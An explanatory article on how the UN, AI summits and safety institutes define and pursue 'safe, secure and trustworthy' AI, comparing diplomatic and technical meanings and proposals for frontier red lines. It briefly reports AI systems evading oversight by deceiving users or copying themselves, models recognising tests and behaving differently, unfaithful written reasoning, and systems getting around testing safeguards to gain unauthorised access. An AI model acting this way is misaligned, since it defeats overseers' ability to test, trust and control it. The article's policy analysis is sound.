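# Making AI systems safe as a global policy goal: what the phrase requires and how international bodies pursue it

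## The bodies, the texts and the basic terms

Making artificial intelligence (AI) safe has been a formal goal of the United Nations since 21 March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, number 78/265, without objection from any member state. The resolution set the standard that civilian AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". Since then, governments have disagreed about what the phrase requires of them and of the companies that build AI, and about who should decide. They have debated these questions at summits, in UN meetings and in smaller groups of states, producing documents that differ considerably in legal force. To follow the debate, readers need to know a few technical terms, what each organisation can do, and which texts oblige governments to act.

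### The technology

Most of the diplomacy concerns *general-purpose AI*, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. An everyday example is a chatbot that can draft a complaint to a landlord, translate a recipe and explain a child's fractions homework. A spam filter is not general-purpose AI because it does only one job. Regulators find general-purpose systems difficult because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

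A *frontier system* is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the newest and strongest model behind a paid chatbot subscription. Governments have defined the frontier by comparison with existing models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower AI that could cause harm. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in late 2026, though it can still do everything it did then, so a rule for "frontier systems" covers a different set of products each year.

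An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools, with little human supervision. An ordinary chatbot asked about trains to Vienna lists some, while an agent looks up the timetable, compares prices, fills in the booking form and pays. An agent's mistakes can therefore be wrong actions as well as wrong text. Ministers had noticed this by May 2024, when they asked for more evidence about models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities" in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and the papers that go with it, as published by the Australian Government.

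An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Its results apply only to what was tested. A tester might give a chatbot the same two hundred requests for a convincing bank-fraud email, first in English and then in Swahili, and count the refusals. The ministers in Seoul wanted to know whether a model could meaningfully help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and whether it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving its users or copying itself without permission.

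### The actors

The *General Assembly* is the UN body in which all 193 member states have one vote each. The *Secretary-General*, António Guterres until the end of 2026, runs the UN's staff, convenes meetings and makes proposals, but he cannot impose rules on governments. Amandeep Singh Gill is his envoy for digital technology.

Two UN agencies do much of the work on AI. The *International Telecommunication Union* (ITU), which began in 1865 with telegraph lines, coordinates radio frequencies and network standards. It also organises the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports that the 2025 summit, which included a governance session, had more than ten thousand participants. *UNESCO*, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.

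Outside the UN, the *OECD*, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, issued principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The *G7* is a group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2023 its leaders welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, developed through what they call the Hiroshima Process. Their interest in the process seems to have cooled. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the leaders left it out of their texts at the G7 summit of June 2026. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, presented the UN as a forum that complements the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations.

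The members of the *International Organization for Standardization* (ISO) and the *International Electrotechnical Commission* (IEC) are national standards bodies and committees, which send experts to agree on technical documents. An ISO standard defines the A4 paper size, for example. Neither organisation is a UN agency or run by governments. They write their AI standards together.

*AI safety institutes* are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Britain launched the first in November 2023. In Seoul the next year, ten countries and the European Union (EU) agreed to build an international network of them, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Several institutes have since changed their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards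 and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI gets access to models through agreements with the companies that develop them. Tanner and colleagues report that it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release.

### What each kind of text can do

A *General Assembly resolution* is a recommendation to governments. The legal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) describes resolution 78/265 as a set of goals and principles that creates no rules and starts no work on a binding agreement. However, the Assembly does have power over the UN's own institutions. In August 2025, it created two bodies through resolution 79/325: a Scientific Panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue, where all member states discuss AI.

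A *summit declaration* is a non-binding joint statement by the governments that a host has invited. When the EU's member states approved the statement for the 2025 Paris summit, the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) listed it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. Lawyers call such declarations, like resolutions, *soft law*, meaning agreed texts that state expectations without creating legal duties, though a government that ignores them may face embarrassment.

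A *treaty* creates legal duties, but only for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in May 2024. Parties must take measures to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A *technical standard* sets out requirements precise enough for an auditor to check. In 2023, for example, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Using a standard is voluntary unless a legislator or a customer requires it. Once required, even a standard on record-keeping can change what companies do more than an Assembly resolution can.

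A *company pledge* is a promise made by the companies that build AI systems. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they promised to have testers attack their models and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would handle severe risks. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* adds that they promised to shut down a system if they could not control its most extreme risks. Such pledges are weak because the company that makes the promise also judges whether it has kept it, and can rewrite it.

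Governments and companies have recently begun to sign the same documents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) dates from 9 November 2026. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among its signatories, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Meanwhile, Norway and Finland had gathered 32 states and the European Commission behind a separate call to control frontier models. Both texts are soft law, like earlier declarations.

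### Adoption by consensus

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 by consensus, which means without a vote. The presiding officer asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the text, and it passes if no delegation calls for a vote. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, said afterwards that all 193 members had spoken with one voice. That is a generous reading, because a state that joins a consensus agrees only not to object and may still dislike much of the text. Mishra reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that more than 120 states co-sponsored the American draft. The rest, perhaps seventy, did not object.

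Any delegation can break a consensus by asking for a vote, so drafters need wording that the least willing state can accept. When two governments disagree over a term, drafters usually replace it with a broader one that each can interpret in its own way, or add a qualifying phrase that leaves the decision to national governments. Summit hosts face the same pressure, since a government that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it. The Bletchley Declaration uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times in under two pages of argument, including once in the clause that resolves to act on frontier risks.

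The sponsors of a resolution could outvote the objectors instead. Most questions need only a simple majority, and the most important need two thirds. But a resolution is not binding, so its influence depends on which states support it. According to the Scientific Panel's first report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the United States holds roughly 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A resolution on frontier systems adopted over either country's objections would have little influence on the companies concerned. Keeping both countries in the consensus requires broad wording, which postpones the argument about what the text means until after its adoption.

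### Chronology

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, UK | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly, New York | Resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, South Korea | Leaders' declaration by 10 countries and the EU; ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU |
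| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Statement by 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| August 2025 | General Assembly, New York | Resolution 79/325, on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Declaration by 88 countries and organisations, later 91 |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Summary by the two co-chairs |
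| 23 November 2026 | Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown, Barbados | A call to action, and a call by Guterres for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks |

### Who signed at the four summits, and who did not

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration came from a small meeting on a narrow subject, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign it.

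Six months later in Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate documents with different signatories. The leaders' declaration came from the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The ministers' statement had more signatories and more detail. Its signatories planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. China, Brazil and Ireland appear on neither list. Brazil and Ireland had both signed at Bletchley, so a country's absence does not necessarily mean it was opposed.

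In Paris the two largest powers reversed their positions. China signed the statement, as did India and most EU members, according to the list published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, for different reasons. The British government told reporters that it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too thin on national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The American objection to the statement itself is known only second-hand. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

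All three governments and Russia signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit a year later. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and its declaration drew the most signatures of the four. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days of the summit's close.

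The declaration's wording helps to explain why so many governments signed it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The signatories only "take note" of most of the initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that neither approves nor rejects. The words "safe" and "safety" do not occur. The governments in New Delhi wrote "secure, trustworthy and robust" where the General Assembly had written "safe, secure and trustworthy". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no concrete commitments. The long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence of agreement on safety, and the United States, which did not sign in Paris, may have signed this time as much because of the text as because of any change in its position.

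The UN, by contrast, did not ask governments to negotiate a declaration at either of its two meetings in 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then summarised the discussion. The organisers of the Bridgetown meeting in November planned for pledges and calls to action from about 150 participants, and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Gill told reporters beforehand that the framework Guterres wanted was something countries could use to build their own national arrangements, and that it was "not a treaty" or regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Governments next meet in New York in May 2027, for the second Global Dialogue.

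## What "safe, secure and trustworthy" means in UN texts and what researchers mean by AI safety

Diplomats and engineers can mean different things when they call an AI system safe. Diplomats take their meaning from resolution 78/265, in which the UN General Assembly listed the qualities it expects of civilian AI, while engineers take theirs from *technical AI safety*, research on making AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and stay under human control. The two meanings overlap, but a system can meet one without meeting the other.

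### The definition in resolution 78/265

The definition is easy to miss because the UN General Assembly put it in the preamble, between two dashes, in a sentence about the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that governments set for 2030. It covers only AI systems in the "non-military domain", so it includes face-recognition software used by a police force but not the same software used by an army.

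The definition covers eleven stages of a system's life, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. For most governments, the stages that matter most may be sale and procurement. At the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the Global Dialogue of July 2026, the Costa Rican co-chair said that American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. A health ministry in Lima or Nairobi will mostly buy AI rather than build it, and the definition covers how the ministry chooses a product as well as how a foreign company built it.

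The resolution then lists nine attributes. AI systems should be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, oriented to sustainable development, and responsible. The draft of 11 March 2024, available in an archive copy as AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), has the same nine, so the negotiators had settled the list at least ten days before the Assembly met.

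The Assembly did not define any of the nine attributes or explain which of them make a system "safe", which "secure" and which "trustworthy". Reliability is presumably part of safety. None of the attributes concerns resistance to attack, which is what most engineers mean by security. That subject comes up only later, in an item on safeguards. Human control is not among the nine either, unless "human-centric" covers it.

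The three adjectives change in other official languages. The Spanish version, the UN General Assembly's *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), has only two, because *seguro* means both safe and secure. The second, *fiable*, also appears among the nine attributes, where the English has "reliable", so the Spanish definition is partly circular. The Chinese version, the UN General Assembly's *抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展* (2024), has three, but the first covers both safe and secure and the second means reliable. The Russian version, the UN General Assembly's *Использование возможностей безопасных, защищенных и надежных систем искусственного интеллекта* (2024), is closer to the English, with words for safe, protected and reliable.

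These differences probably come from translators' choices rather than bargaining, but a few affect the meaning. Paragraph 2 of the English text contains a warning that the "standard" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI must promote digital transformation and not hinder it. The UN General Assembly's Spanish text has no word for "standard" there, and the sentence reads as a recommendation of safe systems.

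### What the Assembly asked governments to do

The resolution makes its practical requests mainly in paragraphs 5 and 6. Paragraph 5 has the stronger verb and comes closest to a prohibition. In it, the UN General Assembly "calls upon" states to avoid or stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law, or that put people's rights at undue risk.

The wording is narrow. A city might use face-recognition cameras both to find missing children and to follow journalists. It can argue that the search for children shows the system can be operated lawfully. Critics would have to rely on the words about undue risk, and someone would then have to decide which risks are undue. The Spanish text is wider here because it refers to international law in general, while the English refers to human rights law.

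In paragraph 6 the Assembly only "encourages" governments to act, where appropriate, in line with their national priorities, and while keeping their own regulatory approaches. It then lists seventeen items, six of which begin with the word "Encouraging" and so ask governments only to encourage something.

Several of the items would nonetheless look familiar to a safety engineer. Under these items, developers should identify, test for and reduce risks before releasing a system. Users and third parties should have a way to report technical flaws and, "as appropriate", misuse and incidents after release. Watermarks or labels should help people recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible. People affected by an automated decision should get notice and an explanation, and humans should oversee such decisions, for example by reviewing them. The text mentions the most advanced systems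 only once, at the end of an item on sharing information, and does not mention the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system.

Resolution 78/265 includes an item on testing but does not specify how many failures are too many, how to count them, who should count them, or what should happen to a product that fails. A rule on lead in drinking water, by contrast, typically specifies a maximum concentration, a sampling method, a laboratory to analyse the samples and a penalty for the water company.

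The Assembly also set up no way to learn what governments did about the resolution. It called on UN agencies to report on progress "within their respective mandates and resources", but it did not request a report to itself. It often requests such reports on other subjects. Six days earlier, for example, in resolution 78/264 on Islamophobia, it had asked the Secretary-General to report at its next annual session on what states and the UN had done.

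### What researchers mean by AI safety

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a good source for the technical meaning of AI safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, after a two-day meeting in Singapore in May. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. It covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, so it excludes self-driving cars, which do only one job but fall under the UN definition.

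Researchers divide AI safety into four areas: estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, building systems that behave well, monitoring systems after release and stopping them if necessary, and preparing society for failures that still occur. Preparing society became a separate area only in 2026, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary safety engineering. Engineers first write a *specification*, an exact account of how the system should behave. *Validation* means checking whether the specification would serve users and society, and *verification* means checking whether the finished system meets it. If a lift's specification requires the doors to close within three seconds and they do, the lift passes verification. But if three seconds is too short for a person on crutches, the specification fails validation.

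*Alignment*, a related term, commonly means making an AI system's goals, values and behaviour match what people intend. Since scientists do not know what goals or values today's models have, if any, most of the research in practice concerns behaviour. The definition also leaves open whose intentions count. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call people's frequent disagreement about how AI systems should behave a "fundamentally unsolvable problem", though voting and similar procedures can produce answers that people accept. Validation therefore requires diplomats, or at least someone with the authority to choose, as well as engineers.

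Testers cannot yet verify that a model lacks a given harmful ability or tendency, and it could behave worse than it did in any of their tests. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Some models can now recognise a test and behave differently during it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of the series that governments commissioned at Bletchley, has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves such broader concerns to other assessments, including that of the UN's Scientific Panel. Bias, privacy and environmental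 impacts have close counterparts among the Assembly's nine attributes, namely inclusive, privacy-preserving and oriented to sustainable development.

Technical AI safety deals with present harms, as the UN phrase does, and not only with future catastrophes. The Singapore priorities include sexual deepfakes, the abuse of children's images and chatbots that reinforce the harmful beliefs of vulnerable users. Researchers also differ on how much the term covers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses it for preventing any unintended harm from AI, including large social and economic effects, which is close to the Assembly's usage. The main difference is that engineers mostly describe how a system behaves, while most of the Assembly's attributes describe the system's place in society.

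### Which of the nine attributes engineers can test

| Attribute | What a test can measure | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | How often the system is right, including with unfamiliar or hostile inputs | How many errors are acceptable |
| Privacy-preserving | Whether testers can extract personal data from it | Which data the operator may collect at all |
| Explainable | Whether users get an explanation, and whether it matches how the system reached its answer | Whether the explanation is good enough for the person affected |
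| Inclusive | Differences in error rates between languages or groups | Who should help to design the system, and who should benefit |
| Respectful of human rights and international law | Some effects, such as unequal rates of refusal | Whether those effects break the law |
| Oriented to sustainable development | Use of electricity and water | Whether the system serves a country's development |
| Responsible | Whether there are records of who decided what | Who should answer for harm, and how |
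| Human-centric | Very little | Whether people keep control of what matters to them |
| Ethical | Very little | Whose ethics apply |

Reliability and privacy are mainly engineering properties, and explainability and inclusiveness are partly so. The other five are mostly judgements about a system's role, owners and effects.

Explainability is hard to test. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the United Nations session in Geneva that his firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks. On transparency, he said, ISO calls for a model that its developers can explain, while the EU's AI Act calls for system logs and other evidence. A company could meet either requirement without meeting the other. Another difficulty is that the reasoning a language model writes out does not always show how it reached its answer. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and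 colleagues, reports that models have given a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint in the question.

Even reliability depends on a judgement, because engineers can measure a system's error rate but someone has to decide how low it should be. The acceptable rate is far higher for a film recommendation than for a drug dose.

### One chatbot, two meanings of safe

Suppose a health ministry in West Africa wants to offer pregnant women a chatbot in Wolof. Millions of people speak the language, but developers have little Wolof text on which to train a model. This shortage is already a safety problem. The Costa Rican co-chair told the United Nations session that models often perform less safely in languages with limited digital data. The ministry could therefore learn little about the chatbot's safety in Wolof from good test results in English. The Singapore contributors count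 safety tests in many languages among the persistent gaps in research.

| | Technical AI safety | Resolution 78/265 |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Does the chatbot send a woman with danger signs to a clinic? Does it invent drug doses? Can a user trick it into harmful advice? Can staff monitor it and switch it off? | Does the woman know that she is talking to a machine? Can she reach a nurse instead, or complain? Who sees her messages? Do Wolof speakers get as good a service as French speakers? |
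| What counts as a pass | Fewer dangerous answers than a limit that the ministry and its experts set in advance, first in tests and then in a trial | The resolution contains no limit, so each government decides |
| Who judges | The developer's testers, an outside evaluator or a safety institute, with clinicians who speak Wolof | In practice, the government that bought the chatbot |

Suppose clinicians put 1,000 typical questions to the chatbot in Wolof and find no dangerous answers. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is about 3 in 1,000, so if women ask the chatbot 200,000 questions a year, the result is compatible with up to 600 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that women will ask questions the way the clinicians did, but many will mix Wolof with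 French and spell words as they sound.

This is one reason to follow the tests with a trial. Bengio and colleagues in Singapore compare field tests of AI to drug trials, which begin small and closely controlled and then expand. The ministry could start in three clinics, where a nurse would read every answer before the patient does.

Whether a few hundred dangerous answers a year would be too many depends partly on where women would otherwise get advice. The chatbot may be worse than speaking to a midwife, but it may save lives where the nearest midwife is a day's journey away and women would otherwise ask a neighbour. An engineer can estimate the number of errors in each case, but the ministry, and ideally the women, should decide whether they are acceptable.

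The ministry's reading of the resolution would start elsewhere, with an item in paragraph 6 that says governments should promote AI that preserves linguistic diversity and should take account of multilingualism in the training data. Other items cover bias, personal data, complaints and human alternatives to automated decisions. These are sensible questions for a buyer to ask, but even answering "yes" to all of them would not amount to a pass, and the ministry would be judging its own purchase.

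A system can pass either assessment and fail the other. A chatbot whose operator sells the women's messages to advertisers could do well in tests of its answers but fail the Assembly's attribute on privacy. Another may come with consent forms, a complaints line and an advisory board of Wolof speakers, and still tell a woman with a severe headache and blurred vision, possible signs of dangerously high blood pressure, to lie down and rest. A third might avoid giving dangerous answers by refusing every medical question in Wolof, but it would then exclude the women the ministry bought it for. A good engineer would also reject it, because the specification was wrong.

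Some work would serve both meanings of safety. Segun and colleagues propose an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. An engineer could use the results to learn how often a model fails in Wolof, and a ministry could use them to learn whether it fails Wolof speakers more often than other users.

### "Safety", "action", "impact" and "security"

The UN has kept the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" since 2024, but the theme of governments' AI summits has changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi declaration left out the word "safety".

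The omission in New Delhi may be weak evidence of India's own views. In the same month Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, in which he called safety and security "critical priorities". He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, also wrote a foreword, but he used the word "safety" only in the report's title and his own job title, and wrote instead about security, opportunity and growth.

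Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and explained why. When Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, his department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute CAISI in June. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would support American innovation while checking that commercial systems met national security standards.

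By "security", the British government meant above all protecting the country from people who use AI to attack it. Engineers usually use the word differently. For Segun and colleagues, AI security is mainly the protection of models, data and infrastructure from attackers. Spanish uses "seguridad" for both security and safety, so a translator would have to add an explanation to distinguish either of these meanings from safety.

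In December 2025 the institutes' network also changed its name, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes work that all the members do and avoids the word "safety", on which they no longer agree. Seven months later in Geneva, Rebecca Finlay, the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI and the other co-chair of the United Nations session, still spoke of a network of "AI Safety and Security Institutes".

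It is doubtful that much changed besides the names. The British institute still provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which includes a chapter on loss of control. The Japanese and South Korean institutes sent participants to Singapore under their original names. In November 2026 the word "safety" returned to official use in the titles of the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit. A name change is better evidence of what a government wants to be heard saying than of what its testers do.

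### Whether the UN phrase is too broad to guide anyone

The objection to the phrase is that almost any government could already claim to follow it. The Costa Rican co-chair came close to this view at the United Nations session in Geneva, though she did not criticise the resolution by name. She said the world does not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She was still asking for shared terms and comparable classes of risk more than two years after the Assembly had adopted its definition.

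The US ambassador told the General Assembly that the United States, which sponsored the resolution, had worked on the text with over 120 countries to cement a global consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. She called the result "just the first step", according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The co-sponsors included China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, which would probably have struggled to agree on an error rate and even more on an inspector.

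The resolution can guide an official drafting a country's first AI law, because the seventeen items in paragraph 6 would make a reasonable outline. It can also help a procurement officer who needs a list of questions for a supplier. It is of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a model is ready for release.

Broad wording can also guide conduct when somebody applies it to specific cases. In many countries the law requires drivers to take reasonable care, a standard no more precise than "responsible" or "human-centric". Drivers know roughly what it means because courts have applied it to thousands of accidents. No international court, regulator or inspector applies the nine attributes, which probably limits their influence more than their vagueness does.

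The reply about consensus is also weaker than it appears, because broad wording can put states off signing. Vagueness was one of Britain's reasons for not signing in Paris. The need for broad attributes also does not explain why there was no follow-up, since the Assembly could have left all nine undefined and still asked the Secretary-General to report on what governments had done. The comparison with the resolution on Islamophobia is imperfect. That text went to a vote and 44 states abstained, so it does not show that states would have accepted a similar request on AI by consensus. But a request for a report commits governments to very little, and nothing in the public record of the adoption suggests that anyone objected to one.

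Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue has the job of ruling on whether a particular system is safe, secure and trustworthy. Costa Rica has proposed that, before the Dialogue meets again in 2027, governments make progress on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. If they do, a ministry choosing a Wolof chatbot could at least compare different suppliers' evidence.

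## The view that safety means common limits and tests for the most capable systems

A health ministry can choose between chatbots, but it has no say in how a few companies train and test the models behind them. Many people who work on international AI policy think governments should deal with those models first, by agreeing on minimum requirements for frontier systems and on ways to check whether developers meet them.

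Supporters of this view include Guterres and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Chinese and Western scientists have issued similar joint statements since 2023 at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These supporters have different priorities. Guterres, for example, spends at least as much time in his speeches on children, inequality and autonomous weapons as on frontier systems.

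### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with the fact that harm from these systems can cross borders. Asked at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reports. But Barbados can regulate only the bank, not a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, and it has no seat in the legislature that can.

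Supporters of this view then argue that developers cannot yet guarantee control of the systems they build. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, a group of leaders organised by Norway and Finland wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. People disagree about how much worse such incidents could become, but the argument requires only that a developer cannot rule out a serious failure before release.

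Competition discourages any one developer from slowing down alone. Suppose two companies are about to release new models, and each could spend another three months on tests. A company that waits alone loses customers to the other, but neither is at a disadvantage if both wait. Both may therefore release immediately, even if each would prefer that both wait.

If each company would delay its release once it knew that the other was waiting, a trusted inspector who can confirm the delay may be enough. If a company would release anyway to take the other's customers, somebody also has to impose a penalty. The industry seems to include both kinds of company. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).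 Inspection without penalties would probably not restrain Nvidia and Meta.

Governments are in a similar position, because each fears that strict rules will help its rivals. Guterres said in September that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). Supporters conclude that countries need common minimum rules. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres argued that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world and "protects no one".

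That last claim is too strong. A large market with strict rules can protect its own residents, and buyers elsewhere too if companies sell the same version everywhere. But sales rules do little about harm that occurs before a sale, for example if thieves copy an unreleased model or an agent breaks out of a test environment. Only the country where the developer works can easily regulate that stage.

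This strengthens the case for common rules, but it also raises a difficulty for the UN. If most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, an agreement between those two might remove much of the danger without the other 191 members. Guterres's answer is mainly about legitimacy. He said in Bridgetown, according to allAfrica, that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. They would bear some of the harm, so they have a claim to be heard, but their presence would not necessarily make the rules more effective.

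### What the common rules would contain

In Geneva in July, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. A *baseline* is a minimum requirement that several countries agree to apply to a class of AI systems. For example, they might bar companies from releasing a frontier system until outside experts have tested whether it helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus. A common method would specify who counts as untrained, how long that person has, and how much help is too much. Guterres has not proposed any such figures.

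The leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September went into more detail. They made three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make expertise and trusted evaluation available in every region.
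- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders addressed the first request to companies, which is odd because only a legislator can make a test mandatory. The request does usefully specify that evaluators need "sufficient access". An evaluator who can use only the public version of a chatbot learns how hard it is to get past its refusals. To learn what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, the evaluator needs a version without them, and often the developer's records as well.

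The leaders used their weakest verb, "explore", in the third request. But the institution they describe would have an unusual power to convene governments when a model crosses a threshold, rather than on a scheduled date. The President of Finland listed leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission as the first signatories. The countries included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

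A *red line* is a use or behaviour of AI that governments prohibit outright. The Global Call asks governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. It gives examples but leaves the choice to governments. The scientists at the International Dialogues had already written a list in Beijing in March 2024. A third list comes from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a separate campaign, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. The declaration would also prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

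| Proposed red line | Who proposed it | What an inspector would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval | Beijing dialogue; the Pro-Human declaration has a similar rule | That the system lacks the ability, or cannot use it |
| AI that substantially helps people to design weapons of mass destruction | Beijing dialogue | How much more people achieve with the system than without it |
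| AI that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself | Beijing dialogue | Whether it can break into realistic test networks |
| AI that makes the final decision in justice, healthcare or policing | Guterres, July 2026 | Whether officials can overrule it, and ever do |
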